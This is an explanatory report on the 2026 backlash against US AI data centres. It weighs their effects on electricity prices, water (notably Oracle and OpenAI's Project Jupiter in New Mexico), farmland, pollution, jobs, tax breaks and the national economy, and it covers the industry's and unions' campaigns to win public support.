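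How much a data centre's own power plant helps other customers depends on whether the plant is new. If a technology company takes over the output of an existing plant, less power is left for everyone else. FERC has ordered PJM to prevent such deals unless the plant's owner or the technology company pays for the resulting grid upgrades, but that payment doesn't replace the lost electricity. Many of these data centres also want a grid connection in case their own plant breaks down, so the grid must keep some capacity ready for them. A data centre could open three to five years sooner if it brought its own supply and agreed to draw less from the grid at times of strain, according to research that Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite. New gas plants also draw objections, including over the water some of them use for cooling.

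### The White House agreement

On 4 March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House (Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*). They promised to "build, bring, or buy" enough new power for their data centres and to pay for the lines and substations those centres need. According to TechInformed, they also agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, pay those rates whether or not they used the electricity, and make their backup generators available in emergencies.

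If the companies kept all these promises, they would remove most of the costs described above. But the pledge is voluntary and has no penalties. Inside Climate News' *Big Tech Signs Trump Pledge to Pay Data-Center Power Costs* judged it unlikely to bring quick relief on bills, and noted that utilities and regulators would have to put it into practice. Companies can offer to pay higher rates, but they can't set them. The pledge also doesn't cover companies that didn't sign it, including many of the developers that build data centres and rent them to technology companies. Anthropic wasn't among the seven signatories, though it had made a similar promise in February.

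The White House and the governors of all 13 PJM states, Republicans and Democrats, had already intervened in PJM in January. They wanted technology companies to pay for new power plants through 15-year contracts. In *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), the White House predicted that this would lead to the largest single development of power plants in American history. By November, PJM had designed a purchase along these lines but had not begun it, and it might be for only 630 megawatts. Private contracts between technology companies and power plants could still add more.

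Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, want to replace promises with a legal test. Their GRID Act would bar any data centre above 20 megawatts from connecting to the grid until it had shown that it would not raise other customers' prices. That would be very hard to show in PJM, because an expected data centre can raise the auction price years before it opens.

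## Do data centres take water and farmland that others need?

Nationally, data centres use far less water than farms do and occupy very little farmland. One large data centre can still strain a small town's supply or a shrinking aquifer, the underground layer of rock or sand that wells draw from. Its water use depends mainly on how it cools its computers and where its electricity comes from, and residents often can't find out either before a vote.

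### Two ways to cool a computer

With evaporative cooling, water carries the computers' heat to a tower, where some of the water evaporates. Each litre that evaporates removes about 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat. A centre giving off 100 megawatts of heat would evaporate more than 900,000 gallons a day if it removed all of it this way. Most use less, because cool outside air removes some of the heat for much of the year.

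A closed-loop system circulates liquid through sealed pipes. The liquid picks up heat from the computers and releases it to the outside air through radiators or chillers. After the first fill, the system needs only small top-ups. But the fans and chillers use more electricity than a cooling tower, especially on hot afternoons.

Power plants use water too. An efficient gas plant with a cooling tower evaporates about 200 gallons for each megawatt-hour it produces, and a coal or nuclear plant about 700. Wind turbines and solar panels use almost none. If closed-loop cooling adds 10 megawatts to the demand of the 100-megawatt centre, and the power comes from an efficient gas plant, the plant evaporates an extra 48,000 gallons a day, a small fraction of what the centre saves. But generating the 100 megawatts for the computers themselves evaporates another 480,000 gallons a day, which developers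 who promise closed-loop cooling seldom mention.

Comparisons can also mislead when they mix water withdrawn with water consumed. Withdrawals are everything a user takes from a river or aquifer, and consumption is the part that evaporates or otherwise doesn't return. The US Geological Survey's figures for 2015 are old but still the usual reference. That year, power plants withdrew 133 billion gallons a day and irrigation withdrew 118 billion. But power plants consumed only about 3% of their water, because most of it flowed back into rivers, while irrigation consumed 62%. A data centre with evaporative cooling is more like irrigation, since most of the water it takes evaporates.

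### A small national share, a large local one

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's 2024 report on data centre energy estimated that American data centres consumed about 17 billion gallons of water on site in 2023. Irrigation consumes that much in under six hours. The laboratory estimated that generating their electricity used a further 211 billion gallons, a figure that probably includes evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs. Together, the two equal about three days of irrigation. The laboratory expected hyperscale centres to consume 16 billion to 33 billion gallons on site in 2028. Even the higher number is about 11 hours of irrigation, so the claim that data centres are draining the nation's water is wrong.

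But water supplies are local. A data centre that consumes a million gallons a day takes a little over a thousandth of one per cent of what irrigation consumes nationally, yet it would double the demand for water in a town of 10,000 people who each use 100 gallons a day. Evaporative cooling also needs the most water on the hottest days, when residents are watering their gardens, so the town may have to build pumps and pipes for a peak that lasts a few weeks.

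Pumping a million gallons a day from an aquifer removes about 1,120 acre-feet a year (an acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot). Suppose the aquifer lies under 20 square miles, or 12,800 acres, and 15% of its volume is water that can drain into a well. The water table would then fall by 1,120 ÷ (12,800 × 0.15), or 0.58 feet, which is about seven inches a year if no rain or river water replaces it. The drop would be larger close to the well, and a neighbour with a shallow well might have to drill deeper.

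Data centres vary in how much water they use. Meta's centre near Los Lunas, New Mexico, has averaged 213.4 acre-feet a year, or about 190,000 gallons a day, according to *Data Centers and Water Use* (Chakeres, 2026), a presentation from the state office that administers water rights. The site covers 537 acres, so it uses about 0.4 acre-feet per acre each year. Irrigated crops in the desert Southwest usually need several times that, so a farm on the same land would probably have used more water. The city of El Paso, Texas, has allowed another Meta site up to 1.5 million gallons a day but expects it to average about 400,000, the local journalist Haussamen (2026) reported. Opponents and developers can therefore cite very different but accurate figures for the same site.

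### Project Jupiter

The figures have diverged much more at Project Jupiter, the $165 billion complex for Oracle and OpenAI near Santa Teresa, New Mexico. It is under construction on 1,400 acres of desert scrub, two miles from the Mexican border, and is due to generate 2.5 gigawatts of its own electricity. WNYC's *Worries over water as a giant data center moves* described the lower Rio Grande as a river of sand for most of the year. The river is the main source of water for the aquifer beneath it. Eusebio Ingol Blanco, a water engineer at New Mexico State University, said groundwater levels were falling by more than one or two feet a year.

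In autumn 2025 the developers told the county that the campus would use an average of 20,000 gallons a day. County officials thought this covered everything, including the gas-fired power plants. But Haussamen found that the final agreement limited only "potable" (drinkable) water. The version the commissioners had voted for in September did not include that word. They had authorised their chairman to finish the agreement in private, and it had grown from 359 pages to 1,583 by the time he signed it weeks later.

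In April 2026 the Office of the State Engineer said that the project needed almost a million gallons a day, about 50 times what the county believed it had agreed to. The evidence for that number is weak, because a lawyer for the project had mentioned it to the office's general counsel in an informal conversation and nobody had asked for documents. Oracle wouldn't give its own figure but confirmed that the power plants would use undrinkable water from a nearby farm that grows turf for lawns, and said that the plants' pollution controls depended on that water.

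Oracle then replaced the gas turbines with fuel cells, which make electricity from natural gas without burning it and need much less water. Pitcock (2026) set out the new figures for the company in August in *Project Jupiter's Water Use*. The cooling systems need one fill of 2.5 million gallons for each of four buildings, and the fuel cells need 960,000 gallons. After that, the whole system should use about 168,000 gallons a year. Oracle calculates that average water use over 15 years, including the initial fills, will equal that of nine American households.

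The arithmetic is right, but the total leaves out two larger uses. If staff kitchens and toilets use the average of 20,000 gallons of drinking water a day that the agreement allows, they will use 7.3 million gallons a year, eight times as much as the cooling systems and fuel cells. Construction has used far more. In *New Mexico Supreme Court Asked to Stop Illegal Water Use* (2026), the Center for Biological Diversity, which is fighting the project's well permit, cited state records showing that a new well had supplied more than 103 million gallons between April and 20 August. That is more than seven times what Oracle says the cooling systems and fuel cells will need in 15 years.

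Some opponents have exaggerated too. *New Mexico's massive data center is facing more criticism* (Kinsey, 2026) reports that a state lawmaker thought the site could use as much water as 30,000 homes. At Oracle's average of 100,000 gallons per household, that would be almost four times what the sod farm has the right to pump.

| Project Jupiter's water | Gallons | Households it would supply for a year |
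|---|---|---|
| Cooling and fuel cells, yearly average over 15 years (Oracle) | 0.9 million | 9 |
| Staff use at 20,000 gallons a day, per year | 7.3 million | 73 |
| Construction, April to 20 August 2026 | 103 million | 1,030 |
| The abandoned turbine design at a million gallons a day, per year | 365 million | 3,650 |
| The sod farm's full right of 2,400 acre-feet, per year | 782 million | 7,820 |
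| A lawmaker's claim, per year | 3,000 million | 30,000 |

Other promises from Oracle are also narrower than they sound. In April, Pitcock (2026) promised in *Project Jupiter Water Facts* that the project would drill no new wells for its cooling systems, but the state had approved a new well for construction six months earlier. Oracle also says that a scheme to help local farmers irrigate more precisely will save 21 million gallons a year, more than the project uses. That should be true once the centre is running, but the savings would take about five years to make up for the construction water already pumped by August.

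If the new design works as Oracle describes, the finished complex will use much less water than the sod farm could. The state engineer, Elizabeth Anderson, told WNYC that the project was taking over an existing water right and that "it's not gonna be taking water away from farmers". Colin Cox, a lawyer for the Center for Biological Diversity, replied that the sod farm hadn't been using its full allotment. If so, pumping could rise under the same right. Oracle says the total remains below what the farm withdrew in the past. All three claims could be correct if the farm once pumped heavily and later cut back.

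### The fight over the well

The court dispute is about the construction water. In October 2025 the state used an emergency procedure to let Santa Teresa Capital, the sod farm's owner, drill a replacement well and supply the building site. The procedure involved no public notice, no chance for neighbours to protest, and no hearing on whether moving water from irrigation to construction served the public interest. The Center for Biological Diversity argues that the change required all three.

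On 23 August, the New Mexico Supreme Court stopped the use of the new well. It also paused the state's review of an air permit for the fuel cells, after another group, New Energy Economy, complained that opponents had too little time to study the evidence. Willis (2026), in *New Mexico Supreme Court puts Project Jupiter air proceeding, emergency well authorization*, pointed out that neither order stopped construction. The order on the well didn't affect the project's other water sources. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, backed both challenges, News From The States (2026) reported.

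The opponents' success lasted less than four weeks. On 17 September the court rejected both challenges, according to KSFR's *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges* (2026), and the builders could use the well again. The Center for Biological Diversity filed a new suit in a lower court on 19 November. As it announced in *Lawsuit Challenges New Mexico’s OK of Water for Project Jupiter Construction* (2026), the group is asking for a pause in water use at the site until the state has followed the full procedure. Much of the construction water may be used before a judge decides.

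By then the project's more immediate problem was electricity. Oracle had hoped to switch on the first computers by the end of 2026. *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (Gentin, 2026) reported that in early November the finished buildings still had no power and the developers joined the state in asking for a later hearing on the air permit.

### What the farmers think

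Farmers near Project Jupiter were short of water before it arrived. Eddie Estrada, who grows pecans at weekends six miles away, lost many of his 28 trees and keeps having to deepen his well. In May the US Supreme Court approved a settlement with Texas that requires New Mexico to leave more water in the Rio Grande. To do so, the state must buy out water users and retire 9,200 acres of irrigated farmland within ten years. Micaela Lara Cadena, a Democratic state representative, complained that legislators were "figuring out how to retire farmland to give us a future" while approving a new industrial user.

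Samantha Barncastle Salopek, a water lawyer who ran for the county commission as a Republican, made nearly the same complaint. She objected that residents had received too little information at a time when they had to cut their own water use anyway. *In a divided America, the left and right unite* (Weissert and Montoya Bryan, 2026) quotes her as saying that "those big companies are going to win" a contest for the last of the water. The evidence about Project Jupiter's cooling doesn't support that fear very well. It is more reasonable as a worry about precedent, because a company that can spend $165 billion on one site can outbid any pecan grower for a water right.

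Edward Ogaz, who grows 500 acres of chillies and heads the New Mexico Chile Association, disagrees with her. He believes the promise that the project will use no more water than the sod farm's allotment, and he wants the investment. But he called the county's hurried presentation of the project "a fiasco".

Some residents may end up with better water. In 2023 the state found that managers of the local utility had bypassed its arsenic treatment and sent contaminated water to customers, according to KUNM (2025). Oracle has promised $50 million for local water and sewage systems and says it had paid about 80% of that by August.

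### How much farmland?

Data centres are a minor cause of farmland loss. The American Farmland Trust, which campaigns to protect farms, estimated that housing and other development took 11 million acres of farmland and ranchland between 2001 and 2016, or about 730,000 acres a year. WNYC put the number of new data centres planned or under construction at 3,000, which is higher than other counts. If developers built all of them on farmland, at 500 acres each, the data centres would take 1.5 million acres, about as much as other development took in two years. That is less than 0.2% of the 880 million acres of farmland the United States had in 2022.

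The true figure will be lower because many data centres need much less than 500 acres, companies will cancel some, and others will be built on desert, like Project Jupiter, or on old industrial land. The water settlement will take out of farming an area of southern New Mexico more than six times the size of Project Jupiter's site. People who fear for the country's food supply, as some in Nebraska do, have more reason to worry about suburban housing.

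The local loss can still be serious. The flat sites that developers prefer are often good fields. Many farmers rent part of their land, and a tenant can lose a field without receiving any of the sale price. When a developer pays several times the usual price per acre, neighbours who want to expand may also be unable to afford more land.

### Noise and air

Cooling fans, generators and turbines at data centres make a steady, low-pitched hum. In 2024 Virginia's legislative auditors found that the noise was seldom loud enough to damage hearing or break local rules, but that people living nearby could still suffer from it because it never stopped. Sound from a single source drops by about six decibels each time the distance doubles, so equipment that measures 70 decibels at 100 metres would measure about 52 at 800 metres. Night limits for residential areas are often around 55 decibels.

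On-site power plants cause more serious pollution. In Memphis, Tennessee, Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines beside its data centre before it had an air permit for them. Researchers at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, analysed satellite data for *TIME* in 2025 and found that peak levels of nitrogen dioxide, which irritates the lungs, had risen by 79% right around the site. Satellites measure the whole column of air rather than just the air people breathe, and brief tests by the city that summer found no dangerous levels of the pollutants it checked.

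Project Jupiter's original turbines could have emitted up to 13 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to the permit applications that Haussamen cited. The fuel cells should be cleaner, but they still run on natural gas and release carbon dioxide. In October, Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026) reported that state staff had noticed that some estimated pollutant concentrations had doubled in the latest modelling. A doubled estimate can still be within the legal limit, and a permit hearing is partly meant to establish whether it is.

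### Why ranchers and environmentalists agree about water

Ranchers and environmental groups can share the worries Levy described without agreeing about climate change. A rancher who thinks climate policy is a mistake and an environmentalist who blames global warming for the drought would get the same reading when measuring the water level in a well.

Western water law also gives them a common legal argument. A water right is valuable property, and the rules on notice, protest and hearings protect its owner when neighbours change how they use their own rights. When the Center for Biological Diversity demands a hearing on Project Jupiter's well, it is defending a procedure that farmers depend on. Barncastle Salopek has made a career of working on such disputes.

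Farmers and environmentalists would find it harder to agree on a solution. Oracle's fuel cells use very little water, which addresses much of the farmers' complaint, but they do less for people who object to burning or processing more gas. Environmentalists would prefer renewable energy, which needs a lot of land. Solar panels produce about a quarter of their maximum output on average, so matching Project Jupiter's 2.5 gigawatts would take roughly 10 gigawatts of panels. At six acres per megawatt, they would cover 60,000 acres, more than 40 times the area of the data centre site, so ranchers who joined the protests to save grazing land might well prefer gas.

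## Do the jobs, tax revenue and national benefits outweigh the costs?

Data centres bring real benefits, but often not to the people who bear the costs. Construction workers gain a lot for a few years. A county that taxes the computers can raise a lot of revenue, while a state that exempts them may give up millions of dollars for each permanent job. By the autumn of 2026, the building boom had added only about 0.3% to the national economy.

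### The case for building

President Trump made the case for data centres to local politicians in August, when many candidates of both parties avoided doing so. Speaking at the White House beside cryptocurrency executives, he said that if he were a mayor or governor with "a chance to get a big plant in", he would "absolutely want it" because the jobs and taxes were "enormous" (Levy, *Trump keeps embracing data centers even as they become toxic*, The Times Leader, 2026). On 23 August, Falconer's *Trump says rejecting data centers is "a mistake"* (2026) quoted him as saying that data centres created "tremendous amounts of jobs and money".

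By the end of the month, Trump was warning communities as well as encouraging them. He said data centres would make them "successful and rich" (ABC News, *Let Data Reign*, 2026) and that those that refused would end up "backwards and poor" (Herrington, *Trump Says Communities That Oppose Data Centers Will End Up*, 2026). "If we kill the Golden Goose, you will only have yourselves to blame," he wrote in a message (Basu, *Let data reign*, 2026). He also considers data centres critical to beating China in AI.

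Economists who support the boom expect AI to transform the economy over the longer term, and they see data centres as the infrastructure for that change, much as railways were in the 19th century. *Data Centers: Benefits vs Costs and Risks* (Collyns, 2026) cites a projection that American data centre capacity will grow from 57 gigawatts in 2026 to 240 in 2032, at a total cost of around $10 trillion. Relative to the size of the economy, that would be a bigger investment than the railways.

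### Why the building unions want them

Data centres have brought many construction unions their best work in decades. *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (Levy, 2026) reported a union official's estimate that data centres account for at least 40% of the hours worked by members of the building unions' council in Columbus, Ohio. The share is at least half for an electricians' local around Washington. A boilermakers' local in south-western Pennsylvania, where power plants had been closing, recruited no apprentices for four years and was then assembling a class of more than 200. In E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*, Parker, a Virginia union leader, asked what would be left if lawmakers gave in to the public: "What industry are we allowed to have?"

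Mark McManus, who leads the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, makes a more practical argument. He told Levy that if his union supported a moratorium, "the data centers would still be getting built", presumably by somebody else. The union's internal survey found that its members worked on more than 90% of American data centre projects. But the Associated General Contractors, a trade group, thought union members probably made up about one-third of the workforce on such projects, as in other commercial construction.

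Rob Bair, who heads Pennsylvania's building unions, thinks communities should bargain instead of refusing data centres, for example by asking for changes to the plans or millions of dollars for schools. But unions have also fought measures that would have given communities more bargaining power. They worked against a moratorium in Maine, which the governor vetoed, and against an Illinois proposal that would have made data centres supply their own energy. In Virginia they opposed ending the sales tax exemption for data centres. The exemption supports construction work with money that would otherwise go to the state budget. Teachers and other public employees, many of them also in unions, might prefer that the state collect the tax.

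Other unions are more worried about the AI that data centres run. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) reports that the Teamsters, who represent many drivers, are campaigning against driverless lorries and taxis, and that the AFL-CIO wants limits on AI that monitors workers. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) described blue-collar and white-collar workers as increasingly on opposite sides. A week after the midterms, the veteran union organiser Stephen Lerner urged the whole labour movement to oppose data centres, in Portside's *It’s Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026). A driver or an office worker has more reason to agree with him than an electrician with years of data centre work ahead.

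### Thousands of builders, hundreds of staff

When Louisiana announced Meta's data centre in Richland Parish in December 2024, it expected up to 5,000 construction workers at peak and about 500 permanent employees. Companies and officials have promised similar ratios of construction to permanent jobs elsewhere, though the numbers can be much less favourable for smaller buildings.

| Site | Construction jobs | Permanent jobs |
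|---|---|---|
| Meta, Richland Parish, Louisiana | 5,000 | 500 |
| Related Digital, Saline Township, Michigan | 2,500 | 450 |
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | 2,500 | 750 |
| Typical 250,000-square-foot centre in Virginia | 1,500 | 50 |

The first three rows list promises, while the last comes from a 2024 study of the industry by Virginia's legislative auditors. The study found that about half of those 50 people worked for contractors. Building a centre of that size took 12 to 18 months.

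Richland Parish has about 20,000 people, so many of the 5,000 construction workers must come from elsewhere. They bring business to local restaurants and motels, but they can push up rents, and most will leave when the work ends. The 500 permanent jobs matter more to a place that size than they would to a city. A rural parish with few other employers could reasonably want them, as long as it doesn't pay too much for them.

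National forecasts have the same imbalance. Fortune (2026) reported that the American Edge Project, an advocacy group backed by the technology industry, expects the boom to create about 4.7 million temporary construction jobs but only 697,000 permanent ones.

### What one permanent job costs in tax

Louisiana exempts the equipment in qualifying data centres from its 5% sales tax. Each $10 billion of exempt equipment therefore costs the state $500 million, or $1 million for each of the 500 permanent jobs Meta is expected to create.

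Meta originally planned for about 2 gigawatts. If the computers for one gigawatt cost $30 billion, which is towards the low end of industry estimates, the first set would cost $60 billion. Louisiana would forgo $3 billion in sales tax, or $6 million per permanent job. An employee earning $100,000 pays the state less than $3,000 a year in income tax. Meta will probably replace the chips every few years, and it would pay no state sales tax on the new ones while the exemption lasts.

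The calculation leaves out local taxes, the taxes that builders and suppliers pay, and any payments Meta makes to the parish. It also assumes that Meta would have built in Louisiana anyway. If the company would otherwise have gone to Mississippi, Louisiana would never have collected the tax it gave up.

In 2019 Virginia's auditors estimated that 90% of the investment by companies using the state's data centre tax exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. An exemption can therefore make sense for a single state. But most of those companies would still have needed data centres somewhere, so the states together are giving up tax largely to influence where data centres are built.

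Texas first expected its tax exemption to cost $130 million in 2025, but raised the estimate to $1 billion within two years, according to Good Jobs First, which tracks corporate subsidies and usually criticises them. States can easily underestimate the cost of an uncapped exemption, because it depends on how much companies buy, and AI chips cost far more than ordinary servers. Governor Greg Abbott has promised to end the tax break next year, Levy reported.

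### Why Loudoun County did so well

Loudoun County, Virginia, has about 200 data centres, which pay it nearly $900 million a year in tax. That is around $2,000 per resident and close to half of the county's property tax revenue. Between 2016 and 2025 the county cut its main property tax rate from $1.145 to $0.805 per $100 of value, but house prices rose so much that many people's bills didn't fall.

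Most of the revenue comes from a county tax on the computers. Virginia's exemption covers only sales tax, so the county can still tax the equipment every year, and owners keep replacing it. Data centres add no pupils to the county's schools and need few other services.

A county that gives up its property tax can't expect the same result as Loudoun. Doña Ana County, New Mexico, exempted Project Jupiter from property tax for 30 years in return for payments of $360 million. That is $12 million a year, or a little over $50 per resident, from a complex that could eventually cost $165 billion. The money is still useful to a poor county, and Doña Ana might have got nothing if it had insisted on the full tax.

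Loudoun also began attracting data centres decades ago and has some of the best internet connections in the world, so few counties could copy it. The county now depends heavily on one industry, and its revenue would fall if companies bought fewer computers or kept them longer. Its supervisors still wanted the revenue, but in March 2025 they ended the automatic right to build data centres where zoning had allowed them, so that they could refuse new proposals.

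### What the boom adds to the national economy

Spending on data centres and the equipment in them is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of the American economy. But Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimated that by the third quarter of 2026 the boom had raised gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what the country produces, by only about 0.3% and lowered unemployment by 0.1 percentage points. That increase in GDP is roughly $100 billion a year, or $300 per American.

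Jason Furman, who was President Obama's chief economist, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to compare what happened with a scenario in which data centre spending stayed on its earlier trend. By autumn, spending was 1.3% of GDP above that trend, but imported equipment accounted for about 1 percentage point of this. A server bought from Taiwan counts as US investment but doesn't add to US GDP, because it was made abroad.

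The boom has also raised demand in an economy already near full employment, and the resulting higher interest rates discourage other investment, such as housing. Adjusted for costs, spending on non-residential construction excluding data centres and power fell by 13% over the past year, and spending on factories fell by 22%. Furman doesn't blame data centres for all of this, and tariffs or empty offices may explain much of it.

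The gain is about 0.6% of GDP, including the rise in share prices that came with the boom. This extra wealth goes mostly to shareholders, who may live far from any data centre, and it could disappear. In the model, losing both the boom and the share gains would cut growth by about half a percentage point the following year.

People still quote a much larger figure from the same economist, who calculated in 2025 that investment in computing equipment and software had accounted for 92% of economic growth in the first half of that year. He added that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other industries, perhaps making up for about half of the lost growth, Fortune (2025) reported. Supporters who quote the 92% without this caveat exaggerate what the country would have lost.

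The main effect on jobs is in construction. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction jobs tied to data centres have grown by 319,000 since 2022 relative to the trend in construction as a whole (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Its estimate in June was 212,000. In November, when total US employment fell by 6,000, the specialist contractors who do much of this work added 8,800 jobs.

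Lichtenberg points out that the 319,000 figure isn't a headcount and that the work ends when construction does. The figure may also overstate the number of new jobs. If an electrician moves from a cancelled factory to a data centre, the gap between the two kinds of construction grows, but the number of people working stays the same.

None of these estimates includes the benefits of AI itself, which are the main reason to build data centres. So far, those benefits are hard to find in national statistics. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by four Federal Reserve staff economists that was mostly finished in June, found that AI's effects on productivity and jobs appeared small. Past technologies also took years to raise productivity, so supporters could still be right. But a town would share in those gains even if the data centre were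 built elsewhere.

### Would refusing a data centre help China?

Trump, technology executives and union leaders argue that America needs data centres to stay ahead of China. The country with more computing power can train better AI models and run more of them, they say, and AI will matter for military and economic strength. On this view, a town that refuses a data centre is putting its own comfort before national security.

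The China argument is weak against one town's refusal. A 1-gigawatt campus is less than 2% of American data-centre capacity, and the developer will usually look for another site. When Tucson refused to annex the land for Project Blue, the developer carried on outside the city limits. McManus's argument that the data centres would get built anyway also weakens the China argument, because a refusal that only moves a building doesn't help China.

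Moving a project delays it, because a developer that has spent two years waiting for a grid connection may have to start again somewhere else. If enough counties refuse data centres, the best remaining sites fill up and the delays grow. A national moratorium, or long pauses in several large states at once, would be a much bigger obstacle and would give companies a strong reason to build abroad.

Collyns thinks companies could train models in places with cheap energy, such as the Middle East, but would need to answer users' requests from nearby to avoid delays. The consultancy Deloitte estimates that answering requests made up about two-thirds of AI computing in 2026, so by this argument most of the work would have to stay in the United States. The argument is convincing for self-driving cars but less so for chatbots. Signals travel through fibre-optic cable at about 200,000 kilometres a second.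 A round trip between New York and Abu Dhabi, which are 11,000 kilometres apart, therefore takes at least 0.11 seconds. People already wait several seconds for a chatbot's answer, so more of the work could probably move abroad than Collyns suggests.

American companies that couldn't build at home would be more likely to build in the Gulf or Europe than in China, and they would still own or rent the computers, though a foreign government could restrict access to them. The United States also starts with a large lead. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the country had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters the group tracked, compared with 15% in China. A long national halt might reduce that lead, but a one-year pause in a single state would hardly change it.

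### How the industry answered its opponents

By late summer, companies were spending heavily to change people's minds about data centres. *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (Curi, 2026) reports that Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to the super PAC Leading the Future, had about $50 million for advertising, research and local organising, and was starting a campaign in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. One of the group's posts began "Data centers are not evil," according to *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (Ecarma, 2026), published in a newsletter critical of the industry. The group doesn't have to name its donors, which is awkward for an industry that people already accuse of secrecy.

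Build American AI accepted part of the opponents' case. It said that communities must benefit first, and praised Texas for making companies pay for what they use. By then, Governor Abbott had paused new grid approvals and said that data centre companies had "dug their own grave". If an industry group considers Texas a model, it probably no longer expects a return to the easy approvals of 2024.

A second group, the American Infrastructure Alliance, started on 28 September with support from OpenAI, the investment firms Blackstone and SoftBank, the data centre operator QTS, and unions including the electricians, plumbers, ironworkers and sheet metal workers. It called itself the first nationwide coalition of labour and business of its kind (American Infrastructure Alliance, 2026). It planned to begin in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina, according to *AI giants,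 unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026). It offered to help states write data centre standards in 2027 and hoped to avoid moratoriums in return.

This is also an alliance across party lines. The unions usually support Democrats, while Blackstone's chief executive, Stephen Schwarzman, is a prominent Republican donor. Unlike the farmers and environmentalists in Murdock, its members have a joint organisation and a budget of millions of dollars, but they have much less public support. In the group's own Ohio poll, 67% of respondents viewed data centres unfavourably and 18% favourably. Nichols reported that these numbers reversed when data centres promised low electricity costs, jobs and tax revenue. But voters may not know that a data centre the size of four football pitches can employ as few as 50 people, or that the state has waived the sales tax.

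Technology companies had been courting the unions for months. OpenAI agreed in March to support union jobs and apprenticeships (Axios, *OpenAI bets on union labor to scale AI infrastructure*, 2026), and Microsoft offered building workers free AI courses in April (Axios, *Microsoft partners with construction unions on AI boom*, 2026). Meta followed with a training programme in August, by which time local feeling had soured (Hutchinson, *Meta partners with North America's Building Trades Unions*, 2026). These programmes help companies find skilled workers and give them allies who will speak at council meetings, where union members are sometimes the only people in favour. Union members sometimes antagonise residents at these meetings, as in Joliet, Illinois, where Alicia Morales complained that they had "bullied a lot of people" on their way in.

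Companies also offered money directly to communities. Microsoft promised in January 2026 not to ask for local property tax breaks, which would give a county some of Loudoun's advantage without any bargaining. Most offers are fixed sums, like Oracle's $50 million for water and sewage systems near Project Jupiter. In Saline Township, the payments for fire services and farmland came to $12 million, which is less than 0.2% of the project's $7 billion cost but more than $5,000 for each of the township's 2,277 residents. That is about half the $10,000 that the typical sceptic in the University of Virginia's survey wanted for accepting a data centre, and none of it goes to residents in cash.

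## Is the quarrel about data centres, or about Big Tech and the system?

Many opponents of data centres object mainly to the costs, as they would with any large plant nearby. Companies that offer a town money for fire engines or water pipes assume that this is the objection and that money can cover those costs. But during 2026 data centres also became a target for anger about lost jobs, surveillance, billionaires, and politicians who seem to work for billionaires. Surveys support both explanations, but those that point to this broader anger are mostly more recent.

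### The case that people object to the building

Elena Schlossberg, who campaigns against data centres in Prince William County, Virginia, described the fight to Fortune (2025) as "people who live here versus people who want to industrialize where we live", and said it had never been Republicans against Democrats. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a woman from a small town in Georgia told a focus group much the same. She talked about water and about 40 people losing their homes, and called it "just very personal".

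Rural Americans were also fighting large developments before most of them had heard of an AI data centre, so their opposition evidently doesn't depend on Big Tech being involved. One reader of the left-leaning news site Talking Points Memo had spent more than two years at township meetings in Michigan for a book, at first about wind and solar farms. Farmers who could lease land to a utility wanted the income, while neighbours with smaller plots got a changed landscape and no money. The disputes led to shouting and recall elections. When data centre developers arrived in early 2025, large landowners and their neighbours split in the same way, except that the landowners were now selling their land instead of leasing it.

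In November 2025 YouGov asked 1,000 Americans about four kinds of large project in their area. Harvard University's Salata Institute reported the results in *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), using a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). Data centres scored 0.51, above petrochemical plants (0.37) but below car factories (0.57) and online-shopping warehouses (0.61). Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed the survey, concluded that people judge data centres "the way they judge other big industrial projects nearby".

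Ansolabehere also found that people who expected a data centre to lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support one than people who expected it to raise them. About half of that difference disappeared once he accounted for pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Expected quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor.

This supports the local explanation less than it seems to, because "quality of life" is vague enough to cover almost any reason for disliking a project. People could give that answer whether they dread the noise or dread living next to Elon Musk's computers.

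### The case that people object to what it stands for

A town board can refuse to rezone land for a data centre, but it has no say over whether OpenAI releases a new model or whether an insurer uses it to replace clerks. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) argues that data centres have become a proxy for AI because they are its most visible part, and that the underlying question is whether elected institutions or a few executives will control the technology. The Verge's *The left and right agree on one thing* similarly describes them as a physical target for people's fear and frustration.

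People who wanted to influence AI in other ways had reason to think Washington wouldn't help. Cooper (2026), in *Big Tech Crashes Headlong Into American Democracy*, recalls that in 2025 almost every House Republican voted for a version of Trump's tax and spending bill that would have banned state and local AI regulation for ten years. Cooper reads the ban as covering data centres too. The Senate removed it 99 to 1. A Pittsburgh voter quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer felt that elections made no difference to data centres either, since governors and mayors were "all on board".

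Some protests took place at company offices where nobody was proposing to build a data centre, so they make little sense as complaints about a building. A joint campaign involved more than 40 protests in August, according to an In These Times article by Stephanie Jordan, who opposes a data centre for nuclear weapons research in Ypsilanti, Michigan, and Mary Armas, a high school student worried about AI in her classroom. More than 300 people rallied outside the New York office of Palantir, whose software helps the government find people to deport, and others were arrested at OpenAI's lobbying office in Washington.

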